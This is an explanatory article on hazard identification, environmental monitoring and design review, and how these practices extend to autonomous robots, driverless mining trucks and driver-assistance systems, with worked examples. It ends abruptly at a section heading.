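# Hazard identification and design review for assuring the safety of autonomous systems

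## What are hazard inspection, environmental monitoring and design review?

Hazard inspection, environmental monitoring and design review are routine practices that safety engineers use to find dangers in a workplace or a machine before anyone gets hurt. In an inspection, they look at the workplace and the work done there. In environmental monitoring, they measure conditions such as noise, heat or gas and compare the readings with a limit. In a design review, they check the plans for a machine before anyone builds it or switches it on. *Health and Safety Engineers*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, lists reviewing plans for new machinery and inspecting facilities among the typical duties of these engineers, who held about 23,800 jobs in the United States in 2024.

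Engineers developed hazard inspection, environmental monitoring and design review for plants and machines that people operate. These practices are less suited to autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, drones, mobile robots and software agents, which make decisions without direct human control. Many of these systems also contain a trained component, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from written rules. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that established safety engineering still applies to autonomous systems, but that engineers have to add to it.

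### Hazards, risks and controls

Harm is injury, illness or death, and in many industries also damage to property or the surroundings. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. For example, an unguarded pulley turning at speed is a hazard even when nobody's hand is near it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, uses this example in *Job Hazard Analysis* (2002), a booklet for employers, in which a worker reaches into the pulley to clear a snag and loses his fingers.

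OSHA's *Hazard Identification and Assessment* treats risk as the product of a hazard and people's exposure to it, so an engineer can lower risk either by removing the hazard or by keeping people away from it, for example with a fence around an industrial robot. In practice, engineers rank hazards by how bad the outcome could be, how likely it is and how many workers it could affect, and they deal with the worst first.

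A control is any measure that removes a hazard, weakens it or keeps people clear of it. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US research institute for occupational safety, ranks controls from most to least preferred: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. For a loud press, these would be removing the pressing step, buying a quieter press, enclosing the press, shortening the time anyone spends beside it, and handing out earplugs. The controls near the bottom depend on people doing the right thing every time. In the pulley case, OSHA's booklet notes that training does little when the accident happens faster than a person can react.

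A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case for a robot in a factory therefore does not show that the same robot is safe in a retirement home.

### Inspection

The simplest form of inspection is the walk-round. The inspection team first reads the workplace's equipment manuals, injury records, earlier inspection reports and exposure readings. Then they walk through every area, including storage rooms and areas where contractors work, with a checklist and usually a camera. OSHA wants workers on the team because they know about problems such as a sticking machine or a loose stair. The team fixes some things on the spot, such as a frayed cord, and records the rest so that someone can later check that they were repaired. OSHA's *Walk-Arounds for Safety Officers* suggests inspecting construction sites every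 week and other types of facility every month. Inspections have to be repeated because tools wear out, maintenance gets missed and people rearrange the work.

A job hazard analysis is narrower and slower. The team picks one job, preferably one that injures people often, could injure them badly, or has recently changed. They watch several workers do it, break it into steps, and work out what could go wrong at each step, what would trigger it, what would follow and how likely it is. In the completed example in OSHA's *Identifying Hazard Control Options*, a worker in a grocery store bakery lifts 40-pound flour bags from a pallet by hand, pours the flour into a mixer and drops the empty bags on the floor. The analysts identify a risk of back strain in the first step, of inhaling flour dust in the second and of tripping in the third. The tripping hazard arises because the pallet blocks the way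 to the bin. Nobody had broken a rule and no equipment had failed, so a checklist of worn parts would probably have missed it. The team's remedies include a lift table, a lid and an exhaust for the mixer, and a new place for the pallet. A worker, a supervisor and a manager sign the form, and the team reviews it when the job changes or someone gets hurt.

Findings from both kinds of inspection go into a hazard log, a record of known hazards, their controls and who is responsible for each. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* comes close to requiring such a log for plants that hold these chemicals. Employers must document how they resolve each finding of a hazard analysis, set a written schedule for the work and tell the people it affects. They must keep the record for the life of the process.

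### Environmental monitoring

People can't see a gas leak or judge a day's noise by ear, so engineers take samples to measure such hazards. For example, the US workplace noise rule, *Occupational noise exposure*, sets a limit of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day and a lower threshold, the action level, at an eight-hour average of 85 decibels. These figures are the same in the current Code of Federal Regulations and in the copy published by OSHA, the regulator. Both thresholds use the A scale, which weights sound frequencies to approximate human hearing.

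Few workers hear one steady level all day, so the rule adds up exposures as a dose:

D = 100 × (C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ)

Here each C is the number of hours a worker spends at one sound level, and T is the reference time for that level. T is 8 hours at 90 decibels and halves with every 5-decibel increase, so it is 16 hours at 85 decibels and 4 hours at 95. A dose of 100 percent corresponds to the limit and a dose of 50 percent to the action level. A worker who spends four hours at 90 decibels and four at 85 has a dose of 100 × (4/8 + 4/16), or 75 percent. The rule converts a dose to an eight-hour average with the formula 16.61 × log₁₀(D/100) + 90, which gives 87.9 decibels for this worker.

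That worker is under the limit but over the action level, so the employer must already offer free hearing protectors, give yearly training, and test the worker's hearing within six months of first exposure and every year after that. Above the limit, the employer must also reduce the noise with whatever engineering or administrative controls are feasible, and may rely on earplugs only for the noise that remains. The gap between the thresholds is useful because it makes employers act while conditions are still lawful. The yearly hearing test measures harm directly, so it can reveal a worker whom the noise sampling missed.

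A fixed noise meter can represent the exposure of everyone in a room if they stay put. If workers move a lot or the noise varies widely, the employer must normally measure each worker's exposure individually. Employers must calibrate the instruments, tell workers exposed at or above the action level their results, and keep the measurements for two years. They must also measure again when a change in production, equipment or controls raises exposure enough to bring more workers up to the action level or to make their hearing protectors inadequate.

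### Design review

Finding a hazard during design is cheaper than finding it on the shop floor. An older guidance page, also titled *Hierarchy of Controls*, explains that elimination and substitution are the most effective controls but the hardest to fit to an existing process, while at the design stage they may be inexpensive and simple. For example, an engineer can easily move a pressure vessel on a drawing.

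For a chemical plant, the process safety rule requires the employer to first compile written information about the chemicals, technology and equipment. This includes flow diagrams, the largest quantity of material the plant will hold, the design of the relief system, and safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure. A team then uses this information to carry out a process hazard analysis. At least one member must have experience of the particular process, and one must know the method of analysis. The permitted methods range from checklists to the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guide words such as "more" and "late" to each intention of the design. The team produces findings and recommendations, and a qualified team must update the analysis at least every five years.

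A second review comes just before start-up. The reviewers check that the plant as built matches the design specifications, that the operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place, and that everyone who will run the process has finished training. For a new plant, they also confirm that a team has done the hazard analysis and that the employer has dealt with its recommendations. Dangerous chemicals may enter the plant only after these checks. A modified plant goes through the same review if the change is large enough to alter the written design information. Management of change, the rule that someone must review a change's effect on safety before it is made, covers both these changes and smaller ones.

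### Four assumptions behind the practices

At an ordinary plant, these practices assume that someone has specified how the equipment behaves, that this behaviour stays fixed, that the environment has known bounds, and that a human operator will handle surprises. The process safety rule reflects all four assumptions. Reviewers can compare a plant with its specification only if it has one. A five-year interval between hazard analyses makes sense only if the plant changes little in that time, apart from changes that have been reviewed. The safe limits on temperature and pressure define the conditions the designers considered. The written procedures must assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. No real plant satisfies the assumptions perfectly, since pipes corrode and people improvise, but most come close enough for the practices to work.

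For example, a robot might carry goods across a warehouse floor where people also walk. A trained component detects people and obstacles in the camera images. Other software then determines whether the robot continues, slows down, steers around the obstacle or stops.

This robot's developers trained its person detector on images, and nobody has written down what a person looks like to it. McDermid and colleagues note that developers who use machine learning do not define the task's objectives directly, and that the purpose of an autonomous system is often only partly stated to begin with. A reviewer can compare a relief valve with its rated pressure, but the person detector has only a data set and a test score, and neither specifies what the robot will do when someone crouches beside a shelf.

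The robot's behaviour may also change over time. If the supplier installs a new version of the model overnight, an inspector the next morning will find the same wheels, camera and warning light, but the robot may respond differently to a person in a dark coat.

Even inside a warehouse's walls, it is hard to predict what a robot will meet, because people drop things, stack pallets in odd places and bring in visitors. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, give the example of a wet floor, which can lengthen a robot's braking distance and make a collision worse. They consider it impossible to describe every scenario in a complex, open place such as a city street. Environmental monitoring is difficult too. The noise rule works because researchers already knew which quantity damages hearing and could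 quantify it. For a camera-based detector, the quantity that matters might be glare, clutter or something nobody has thought to measure.

A forklift driver who sees a spill will slow down without being told to. Hawkins and colleagues point out that conventional systems often rely on a person in this way, whereas an autonomous system has to cope by itself. A supervisor at a screen only partly replaces the driver, because people are poor at watching a machine that rarely requires intervention. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers who took over from an automated car needed around 35 seconds to steady its steering. A slow robot that can stop is an easier case, but stopping can also be dangerous, for example if the robot blocks a fire exit.

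The older practices can still work without an operator. McDermid and colleagues cite the Docklands Light Railway in London, an autonomous system with a good safety record. It has no driver, but its environment is still bounded because physical barriers keep people off the tracks and signalling controls the traffic. The warehouse robot weakens all four assumptions at once, which leaves less to rely on.

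### Frozen models, retraining and learning in operation

How far the second assumption fails depends on when the trained component changes.

A frozen model does not change between releases. If the warehouse robot has one, it is still running the model that engineers tested before release. But the test results may predict its performance less and less well if the warehouse changes. Engineers use the term distribution shift for the gap between the training data and the conditions of use.

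Other suppliers retrain the model between releases, perhaps with images from the warehouse itself, and send out the result as a new version. Someone can review each version before it goes live, as they would a modified plant. The comparison is imperfect because retraining a detector to recognise pallets better can also change how it responds to people, whereas a fitter who replaces a pump knows which part of the plant has changed.

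Learning in operation means that the system's behaviour changes while it is in use, without a new release. The robot might adjust its routes or its speed near people based on experience. This is the hardest case for the traditional practices because there is no start-up at which to hold a review. A robot that passed inspection on Monday may behave differently by Friday, and two robots that were identical when they left the factory may come to behave differently from each other.

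### SACE

SACE is the most systematic attempt among these sources to extend ordinary safety engineering to autonomous systems as a whole. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York first issued it in July 2022 and published version 1.1 in July 2026, mainly with changes to the stage on verification. It is guidance and not a regulation. Its users build a safety case alongside their existing safety process, which SACE supplements and does not replace. Each stage gives them a set of activities and a reusable pattern for one part of the argument. There are eight:

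1. **Operating context assurance.** Engineers define what the system may do on its own, the conditions in which it may do it (its operating domain) and the scenarios it will meet there.
2. **Hazardous scenarios identification.** They work through the system's decisions to find those that could lead to harm.
3. **Safe operating concept assurance.** They set safety requirements for the whole system and, where necessary, a smaller operating domain for use when something has gone wrong.
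4. **Safety requirements assurance.** They pass those requirements down to subsystems and components without losing their intent.
5. **Design assurance.** They justify the design at each level, and an independent person reviews it.
6. **Hazardous failures management.** They look for dangerous failures that the chosen design could itself introduce.
7. **Out of context operation assurance.** They decide what the system should do if it leaves its operating domain.
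8. **Verification assurance.** They collect evidence from testing, simulation or mathematical proof that the system meets its requirements.

The order is not strict. A hazard that comes to light during design sends the engineers back to stage 2 and then forward again.

Stage 2 resembles a job hazard analysis. The analysts break a scenario into steps, mark the points where the system has to make a choice, and consider what would follow from each option. Unlike in a job hazard analysis, they also compare the real state of the world with the system's internal model of it. If a robot continues at full speed towards a box in its path, for example, the remedy depends on whether it detected the box.

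SACE's stated scope is limited to a single autonomous system and to the work engineers do before deployment. The analysis includes that system's encounters with others, but not the extra problems that arise when several systems work together, so a warehouse with fifty cooperating robots needs more than SACE provides. Engineers must think ahead about operation and maintenance, but the guidance does not cover managing safety during those phases. This is tolerable for a frozen model, but for a system that learns in operation it leaves out the period in which the behaviour changes.

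SACE leaves the detailed assurance of trained components to AMLAS, a companion method from York. It also assumes a definition of "sufficiently safe", though agreeing on one can be difficult. Hawkins and colleagues describe a UK Law Commission consultation that offered three ways to compare a driverless car with a human driver, none of which won majority support. SACE is so far supported more by reasoning than by results. It contains short illustrations involving robots, cars and insulin pumps, and its developers leave fuller examples to planned case studies.

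The table pairs the traditional practices with their counterparts for autonomous systems. Some pairs match closely. In one SACE example, a drone that can fly safely in winds below 15 km/h has its boundary set at 12 km/h. This 3 km/h margin serves much the same purpose as the 5 decibels between the action level and the noise limit.

| Traditional practice | Counterpart for an autonomous system | Main added difficulty |
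|---|---|---|
| Walk-round | Survey of the operating domain and its scenarios | No list of scenarios is complete |
| Job hazard analysis | Analysis of the system's decisions, scenario by scenario | The system may act on a false picture of its surroundings |
| Hazard log | Record of hazardous scenarios, with links to the safety case | A new model can make old entries wrong |
| Sampling against a limit and an action level | Runtime monitor, a separate check during operation, with a margin inside the operating domain | The quantity that matters may be unknown or hard to sense |
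| Plan review | Independent review at each level of the design, trained components included | Learned behaviour has no full written specification |
| Review before start-up | Verification and a safety case before deployment | Tests sample only a small part of what the system will meet |

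## How is the place of operation inspected beforehand?

Engineers begin inspecting the place where an autonomous system will work much as they would inspect a factory, by walking round and listing repairs. They also write down the conditions in which the system may operate there on its own, which are called the operating domain. Carmakers call this the operational design domain, and Hawkins and colleagues call it the operational domain model in SACE, the York guidance on autonomous systems. The system's safety case depends on the operating domain because the engineers collect most of their evidence for the conditions it describes. If the system meets something that the description leaves out, nobody has shown that it will behave safely.

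### From a walk-round to a domain model

Engineers begin Stage 1 of SACE by defining the system's capabilities. In one SACE example, a robot delivers small packages around an office but can't load or unload them, so a person has to do that safely. If someone must also watch the robot and step in, the engineers write down where that person's responsibility starts and ends. They usually revise the capabilities and the domain together. For instance, a robot that has to reach the third floor needs lifts in its domain.

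The domain model lists every feature of the place that could affect safety, including those unrelated to the robot's task, such as a visitor who leans on the robot. Choosing the level of detail is the difficult part. Hawkins and colleagues point out that "door" is too vague an entry for the office robot, because lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect a translucent door. The entry must also give the door's material. Similarly, the model for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for children and adults.

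Adding detail quickly multiplies the number of combinations, though. A model with eight features and three possible values for each has 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations. With four values each, it has 65,536. SACE has no formula for choosing the right level of detail, and engineers may have to revise their choice as later analysis shows which differences matter. Hawkins calls this choice an open challenge in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, a separate guide for automated driving. Carmakers can at least start from a checklist published by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. NHTSA drew on more than 50 publications to classify the features of a driving domain, and it gives sample domains for functions such as automated highway driving.

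Next, the engineers define the operating scenarios. A scene is a snapshot, such as a robot in an office corridor that staff also use. A scenario is a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events, such as the robot and a member of staff approaching the same right-angled corner from opposite directions. They describe the system, its goal, the fixed surroundings and everything that moves.

Engineers then validate the domain model by checking that it covers the right features in enough detail. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that experienced people from a range of backgrounds review the scenarios, with simulations to help them understand each one correctly. Engineers can also compare the scenarios with data from systems already in use, since every recorded event should match a scenario. A new site has no such data, but engineers could push the robot along its route by hand and record what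 its sensors pick up.

### Triggering conditions

Many of the conditions that endanger a robot look harmless to a person. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Its central idea is the triggering condition, a condition in a scenario that makes the system react in a way that contributes to hazardous behaviour. The condition does harm only if the specification left something out or a sensor, algorithm or actuator can't perform well enough in that situation.

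For example, low sun reflecting off a polished floor might make a robot's camera system detect an obstacle that isn't there. If the robot then brakes hard, a porter pushing a bed behind it could run into it, even though every part worked as its maker intended. A surveyor who checks only for damage would miss this hazard, so the inspection team needs someone who knows what can cause false readings in the robot's sensors.

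ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four groups by whether the engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the known hazardous group by improving the design or restricting its use, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They reduce the unknown hazardous group by searching for such scenarios through analysis, varied tests and trials in realistic conditions, and they can then deal with each one they find. Nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown, so the engineers have to argue from the thoroughness of the search that few are left.

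SACE divides scenarios by whether they fall inside the operating domain and whether anyone has identified them. The main concern in SACE is unidentified scenarios inside the domain, where the robot is free to act but nobody has considered whether a control is needed.

### A delivery robot in a hospital corridor

Suppose a hospital wants a small wheeled robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to a ward, along a corridor that visitors also use. A pharmacist loads it and a nurse unloads it. A robot engineer, the hospital's safety officer, a porter and a cleaner survey the route together. They walk it at night, at visiting time and while the floor is wet, carrying the robot's sensors. The table shows some of what they might record.

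| Entry | Possible triggering condition | Limit on operation | Test before release | Change to the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl floor | Mopping reduces grip, so the robot takes longer to stop | No deliveries until the floor is dry | Stopping distance on wet vinyl with a full load | Mopping at a fixed time |
| Lighting | Low sun through the end window hides people from the camera | None | Detection of people against glare | Blind on the window |
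| Glass fire door | Laser light passes through the glass | None | Detection of the door when closed and half open | Opaque strip at sensor height |
| Children | A child crouches, or runs out of a side room | Lower speed at visiting time | Detection of child-sized dummies in several postures | None |
| Beds and floor scrubbers | A raised bed overhangs the sensor's field of view | One robot in the corridor at a time | Detection of overhanging objects | Marked bay where machines can pass |

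A limit works only if the staff or the robot can detect when conditions have crossed it. Mopping follows a timetable, so the hospital can keep the robot away from wet floors most of the time, but the team still tests it on wet vinyl because someone may spill a drink. A "no children" limit would be useless in a public corridor, so the team has to test whether the robot can cope with them. Changing the site is often the best remedy when it's cheap. The opaque strip helps on every trip, but it can peel off, so the regular inspection needs to include it.

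Some entries need a calculation. Suppose the corridor turns a corner, and the robot first detects a person beyond it at a distance of 1.2 metres. The robot's stopping distance is

s = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is its reaction time and a is its deceleration. Take a speed of 1 metre per second, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared on a dry floor. The robot stops in 1.0 metre, just short of the person. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, it needs 1.5 metres and hits them. At 0.8 metres per second, it stops in 1.04 metres even on the wet floor.

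That speed limit protects only someone who is standing still. The slower robot still takes 2.1 seconds to stop on the wet floor, and a person walking towards it at 1 metre per second covers 2.1 metres in that time, so the robot would have to detect them about 3.1 metres away. The team should therefore consider changing the site, for instance by moving the route to the outside of the bend or installing a sensor that covers the far side.

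### Workplace robots

Factories have long controlled the place as well as the machine. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), also known as ISO 10218-2, covers robot cells, the areas where industrial robots work. It deals with risk assessment, cell layout, restricted spaces, perimeter guards, minimum distances and ways to stop people getting trapped inside. It excludes medical uses and places open to the public. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot itself and excludes healthcare robots and service robots where the public has access. The hospital robot therefore falls outside both parts, and its engineers can't rely on the factory assumption that everyone nearby is a trained worker.

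*STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), written for the Finnish research institute VTT, describes an industrial yard where an autonomous machine carries goods among pedestrians and vehicles with human drivers. The description covers the machine's size and load, blind spots, crossings, traffic lights, network connections and the electronic tags that people are supposed to wear. According to the description, the machine's safety sensors detect a person at 4 metres at most, but the machine needs about 15 metres to stop from its top speed of 30 km/h on dry asphalt.

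These two figures conflict with the assumption in another entry that the machine can stop within the distance it observes. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so even if all 15 metres were braking distance, the machine could stop within 4 metres only at about 15 km/h or less. At higher speeds, it would have to rely on its navigation sensors, the tags or the traffic lights, and according to the description, some people may not carry a tag. Comparing the measurements reveals a problem that an inspector might miss by watching the machine drive past.

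Berger's worked analysis also leaves out night-time and the effects of Nordic weather, although the machine works outdoors in Nordic conditions. Analysts may reasonably narrow a study this way, but someone must then either analyse the missing conditions separately or forbid the machine to operate in them.

### Autonomous mines

Physical inspection has changed least in mining, where driverless trucks share sites with human drivers and workers on foot. ISO 17757, the standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, defines an autonomous operating zone as the designated area where machines may operate in autonomous mode. People still enter these zones, and the NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) mentions workplace inspections, repairs and road maintenance as reasons. A mine therefore has to plan how an inspector can safely approach the machines.

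*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, is the most detailed of these documents on preparing the site. It recommends that both the system's builder and the mine's operator take part in an initial risk assessment of the site. Mine designers should compare road surfaces, gradients, intersections and loading areas with the builder's requirements, and verify the survey data behind their plans. They should also consider the wireless network's delay, capacity and backup. Once the trucks are running, hazard inspections should check that access controls still keep people out. New laws replaced the health and safety parts of the state's mining legislation in 2022, but WorkSafe WA, the current regulator, still publishes the code.

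Inspectors in New South Wales also start with the place of operation. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) lists five critical controls that inspectors assess for preventing collisions involving autonomous machines. The first two are the layout and construction of the driving areas and the separation of people from vehicles. The others are collision avoidance, suitable autonomous systems, and reliable ways to isolate a machine from its energy sources.

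Inspectors have to compare the ground with the machine's map, as one collision shows. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a control room operator directed an autonomous truck to turn right at an intersection that was in the control system but not marked on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart didn't know that the truck would turn, and the truck, travelling at about 40 km/h, detected the cart too late to avoid it. The driver suffered minor injuries. The cart had a display for following the truck's path, but this didn't make up for the missing signs. Inspecting the road and the map separately might not have revealed a problem with either.

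The survey should also identify places where trucks could lose their radio connection. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes an incident in which two autonomous trucks stopped, as designed, when a communications trailer failed. The trucks then drove forward unexpectedly as two operators tried to board them. The mine therefore also needs a safe way to recover trucks that lose their connection.

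Weather can make an inspection out of date within hours. In March 2019, two autonomous trucks travelling at 27 and 14 km/h collided on a wet road at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine. Nobody was hurt. *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*, published by Mining Technology, notes that the 2015 code's guidance on heavy rain was little more than advice to suspend operations in adverse weather. *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), a newer code from the state's Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety, is more specific about mine roads in general. It calls for clear procedures for inspecting and reopening affected roads after bad weather, with particular attention to stream crossings. It also warns that watering a road to suppress dust must not make slopes and bends slippery. A supervisor must inspect the workplace regularly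 and document each inspection.

Regular inspections can miss obvious hazards. NSW Resources Regulator's *Near collision between haul truck and light vehicle at Maules Creek Mine* (2023) concerns a truck with a human driver, but the lesson also applies to driverless trucks. Supervisors had failed to identify several distractions near an intersection, including a second busy intersection 52.7 metres away and a large rock at the road's edge. The mine had audited its roads without using survey measurements to check whether they met its own standards.

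Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, examined 998 truck incidents at one Western Australian mine. Between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks 866, about a tenth fewer. This is modest evidence that the driverless trucks were safer, because it comes from a single mine and the rates don't show how serious the incidents were. The causes are more useful for planning inspections. The most common hazard was driver awareness for trucks with drivers, and road conditions, including objects on the road, for driverless trucks.

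### Can the list ever be complete?

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can list everything an autonomous system will meet in an open environment. Hawkins and colleagues accept this for places such as city streets, but the template for SACE's safety argument still includes the claim that engineers have identified the relevant scenarios "completely and correctly". Their accompanying advice, more realistically, is to provide evidence that the descriptions are sufficiently complete. Hawkins also reports that brainstorming, checklists and field studies haven't been particularly effective for automated driving, mainly because there are so many situations to consider.

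One reply is to restrict the domain. A mine can fence off an area, build separate roads for light vehicles and stop work in a storm. The Department of Mines and Petroleum suggests starting with a small, simple operation and expanding it gradually. This is the most convincing reply, because a closed site has fewer kinds of events, but the Jimblebar collision happened on such a site. Restriction also gets harder to maintain once the system is useful. The NSW Resources Regulator warns that mine operators may be tempted to broaden the use of autonomous machines without assessing the new risks, which would weaken the existing controls. A hospital is less able to restrict its domain, since it can't close a public corridor for every delivery.

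Engineers can also sample the domain and estimate how much they have missed. Suppose the hospital team records 400 trips along the corridor and finds 30 kinds of obstruction, six of which turn up only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of kinds seen once by the number of observations. This gives 6/400, or a 1.5 percent chance that the next trip will bring a new kind of obstruction. If the robot makes 40 trips a day, the team should at first expect something new about every two days.

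The estimate assumes that future trips will resemble the sampled ones, and it doesn't show whether a new obstruction will be dangerous. Sampling is also likely to miss rare events. A survey of 400 trips has only about a 4 percent chance of including something that happens once in 10,000 trips. At 40 trips a day, that event would occur every 250 days on average, which is often enough to matter if it could kill someone.

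The remaining option is to monitor the boundary of the domain, so that the robot slows down, stops or calls for help when it leaves. This helps with conditions that the engineers listed and can measure, such as a wet floor, but not with conditions nobody thought to include, because the robot may not detect that it has left the domain. For this reason, Hawkins and colleagues also want autonomous systems to be resilient, meaning able to adapt safely to events nobody planned for. A hospital robot can achieve some of this resilience by moving slowly and stopping when it's unsure. This is harder for a car on a motorway, because stopping suddenly may itself cause a crash.

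## How are hazards found in what the system perceives and decides?

A survey of a hospital corridor gives engineers a list of things a robot will meet there, but they must also work out how the robot could misread those things and what it could do wrong after reading them correctly. McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as repeating four steps: it senses its surroundings, builds a model of them, decides what to do and acts. A wrong model can cause a bad decision, but the system can also decide badly with a perfect model, so McDermid and colleagues analyse perception and decisions separately. For perception they use an adapted form of HAZOP, the method chemical engineers use to review plant designs. The analysis of decisions supports Stage 2 of SACE.

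### A HAZOP meeting

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the 1960s for plants where fluids flow through pipes. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend a team of about five to eight people, including designers and plant operators, who meet during final design and before construction. An experienced person from outside the operating company leads them. Suppose they are examining a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor:

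1. **Node.** The team picks one section of the design, in this case the pipe from the pump to the reactor.
2. **Intention.** The designer explains what the section should do, such as deliver 50 litres of water a minute while the reactor is running.
3. **Guide word.** The leader takes a word from a standard list, such as "less".
4. **Deviation.** The team applies the word to the intention and gets "less water than intended".
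5. **Cause.** They look for ways this could happen, such as a clogged filter or a half-closed valve.
6. **Consequence.** They work out what would follow. The reactor could overheat and burst.
7. **Safeguard.** They check what already protects the plant. There may be a temperature alarm, but an operator also needs enough time to respond to it.
8. **Action.** If the safeguards are too weak, they record a problem and name the person who must deal with it.

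The team then moves to the next guide word and, after the last one, to the next pipe. They leave most solutions for later, because the meeting is for finding problems. A medium-sized plant can take about 40 meetings.

Chambers (2025), writing for the science division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, warns that HAZOP, designed for conventional, deterministic systems, may not adequately cover the new risks of AI. The second step is difficult to apply to a trained component, which has no written specification equivalent to the intended flow through a pipe.

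### Guide words for perception

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, largely avoid this difficulty by applying the guide words to the perception software's output. Whatever happens inside a neural network, its output should match the real world closely enough for the system to decide safely. They call a significant mismatch a hazardous internal system state. Small mismatches are unavoidable because every model of the world lags slightly behind events and every sensor has limited resolution. The decision software has to treat the model as true because it has nothing else to check it against.

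| Guide word | In a pipe | In perception |
|---|---|---|
| No | No flow | The system misses something relevant |
| More | Too much flow | It detects several things that aren't there or don't matter |
| Less | Too little flow | It misses several things |
| As well as | A contaminant flows too | It detects something that isn't there |
| Part of | An ingredient is missing | It misses one element of the scene |
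| Other than | The wrong substance flows | It puts an object in the wrong class |
| Reverse | Flow runs backwards | It gets a direction wrong, such as towards or away |
| Early | Flow starts too soon | It identifies an object sooner than necessary and may react needlessly |
| Late | Flow starts too late | It identifies an object too late for a safe response |
| Intermittent | Not in the standard list | It detects an object in some images but not others, or keeps changing its class |

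Molloy and McDermid dropped the standard words "before" and "after" because the content of the model matters more than the order the system filled it in. They added "intermittent" after studying real malfunctions. Several of the words overlap, and Molloy and McDermid suggest that experience may allow a shorter list.

Their examples include an aircraft guidance system that detected joins in the concrete as taxiway lines ("more"), and a Tesla that classified the moon as an amber traffic light ("other than"). If the Tesla had slowed down in response, a driver behind might have hit it. But not every deviation is dangerous. At one level crossing, a detector missed some partly hidden pedestrians but found the one most exposed to traffic, so the car's behaviour was arguably still safe. To judge whether a deviation is dangerous, a team therefore has to know how the rest of the system uses the information.

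The clearest case for the last two guide words is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car's software identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact, which is a "late" deviation. In the preceding seconds it had repeatedly changed her classification, which is "intermittent", and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. At one point it predicted that she would travel along the turning lanes, although she was crossing the road. A count of missed objects would not have revealed these problems, because the car had detected something there all along.

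### Part of a road-vehicle analysis

Molloy and McDermid tried the guide words on several driver-assistance functions. They concentrate on a camera-based system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane and a radar-based cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. An appendix adds others, including automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning. They assume that engineers have already analysed the whole vehicle and chosen its sensors. For each function, they first describe a scenario, including the type of road, the goal and what counts as failure. They then apply guide words to each piece of information that the function needs and consider the results on motorways, main roads and city streets. These are some of their entries, in simplified form:

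| Information | Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivable area | As well as | The system includes ground beside the road | The car drives onto a verge, cycle lane or pavement |
| Lane markings | More | The system detects extra markings | The car crosses into another lane, perhaps into oncoming traffic |
| Curve ahead | Less | The bend seems gentler than it is | The car doesn't slow down enough |
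| Speed relative to the vehicle in front | More | The reported value is too high | The car leaves a longer gap and another driver cuts in |
| Distance to the vehicle in front | Reverse | The reported distance is negative | The car speeds up when it should slow down |

The third entry can be illustrated with the formula for a car's sideways acceleration in a bend, a = v²/r, where v is the car's speed and r is the bend's radius. Molloy and McDermid give 3 metres per second squared as a normal limit. On a bend with a radius of 250 metres, the car stays within that limit at speeds up to √(3 × 250), or 27.4 metres per second (about 99 km/h). If the camera system estimates the radius as 400 metres, the car may enter at 34.6 metres per second (125 km/h). Its actual sideways acceleration is then 4.8 metres per second squared, which exceeds the limit even though the steering and brakes are working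 perfectly.

The last entry is physically impossible because a forward-facing radar can't detect a vehicle behind it. It is still worth recording because it leads to a requirement that the software reject such values. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it didn't respond to impossible values.

Molloy and McDermid say these problems are turning up in cars already on sale, in reply to the objection that competent designers would find them anyway. This shows that designers need a better method, but not that this one would have found the problems in time. Their analysis is an illustration, and they had only begun to try the method on a small delivery robot.

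The illustration also has gaps. The lane-centring tables repeatedly list "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a cause, but this doesn't help an engineer much. A team can check the filter if there is too little cooling water, but after finding a misread lane marking it still doesn't know whether the cause is shadow, worn paint or a shortage of similar roads in the training data. The tables also have no entries for "early" or "late", although a car that recognises a bend too late will also enter it too fast.

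The tables for automatic emergency braking contradict each other. One lists braking too early as the effect of overestimating distance, while another correctly lists braking too late. A mistake like this could lead to a requirement that guards against the wrong error, so someone outside the team should check the finished tables.

The method also treats each kind of sensor separately. This helps engineers work out when radar can make up for a weak camera, but events that affect both at once need a further analysis, which Molloy and McDermid leave to later work.

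### Decision points in SACE

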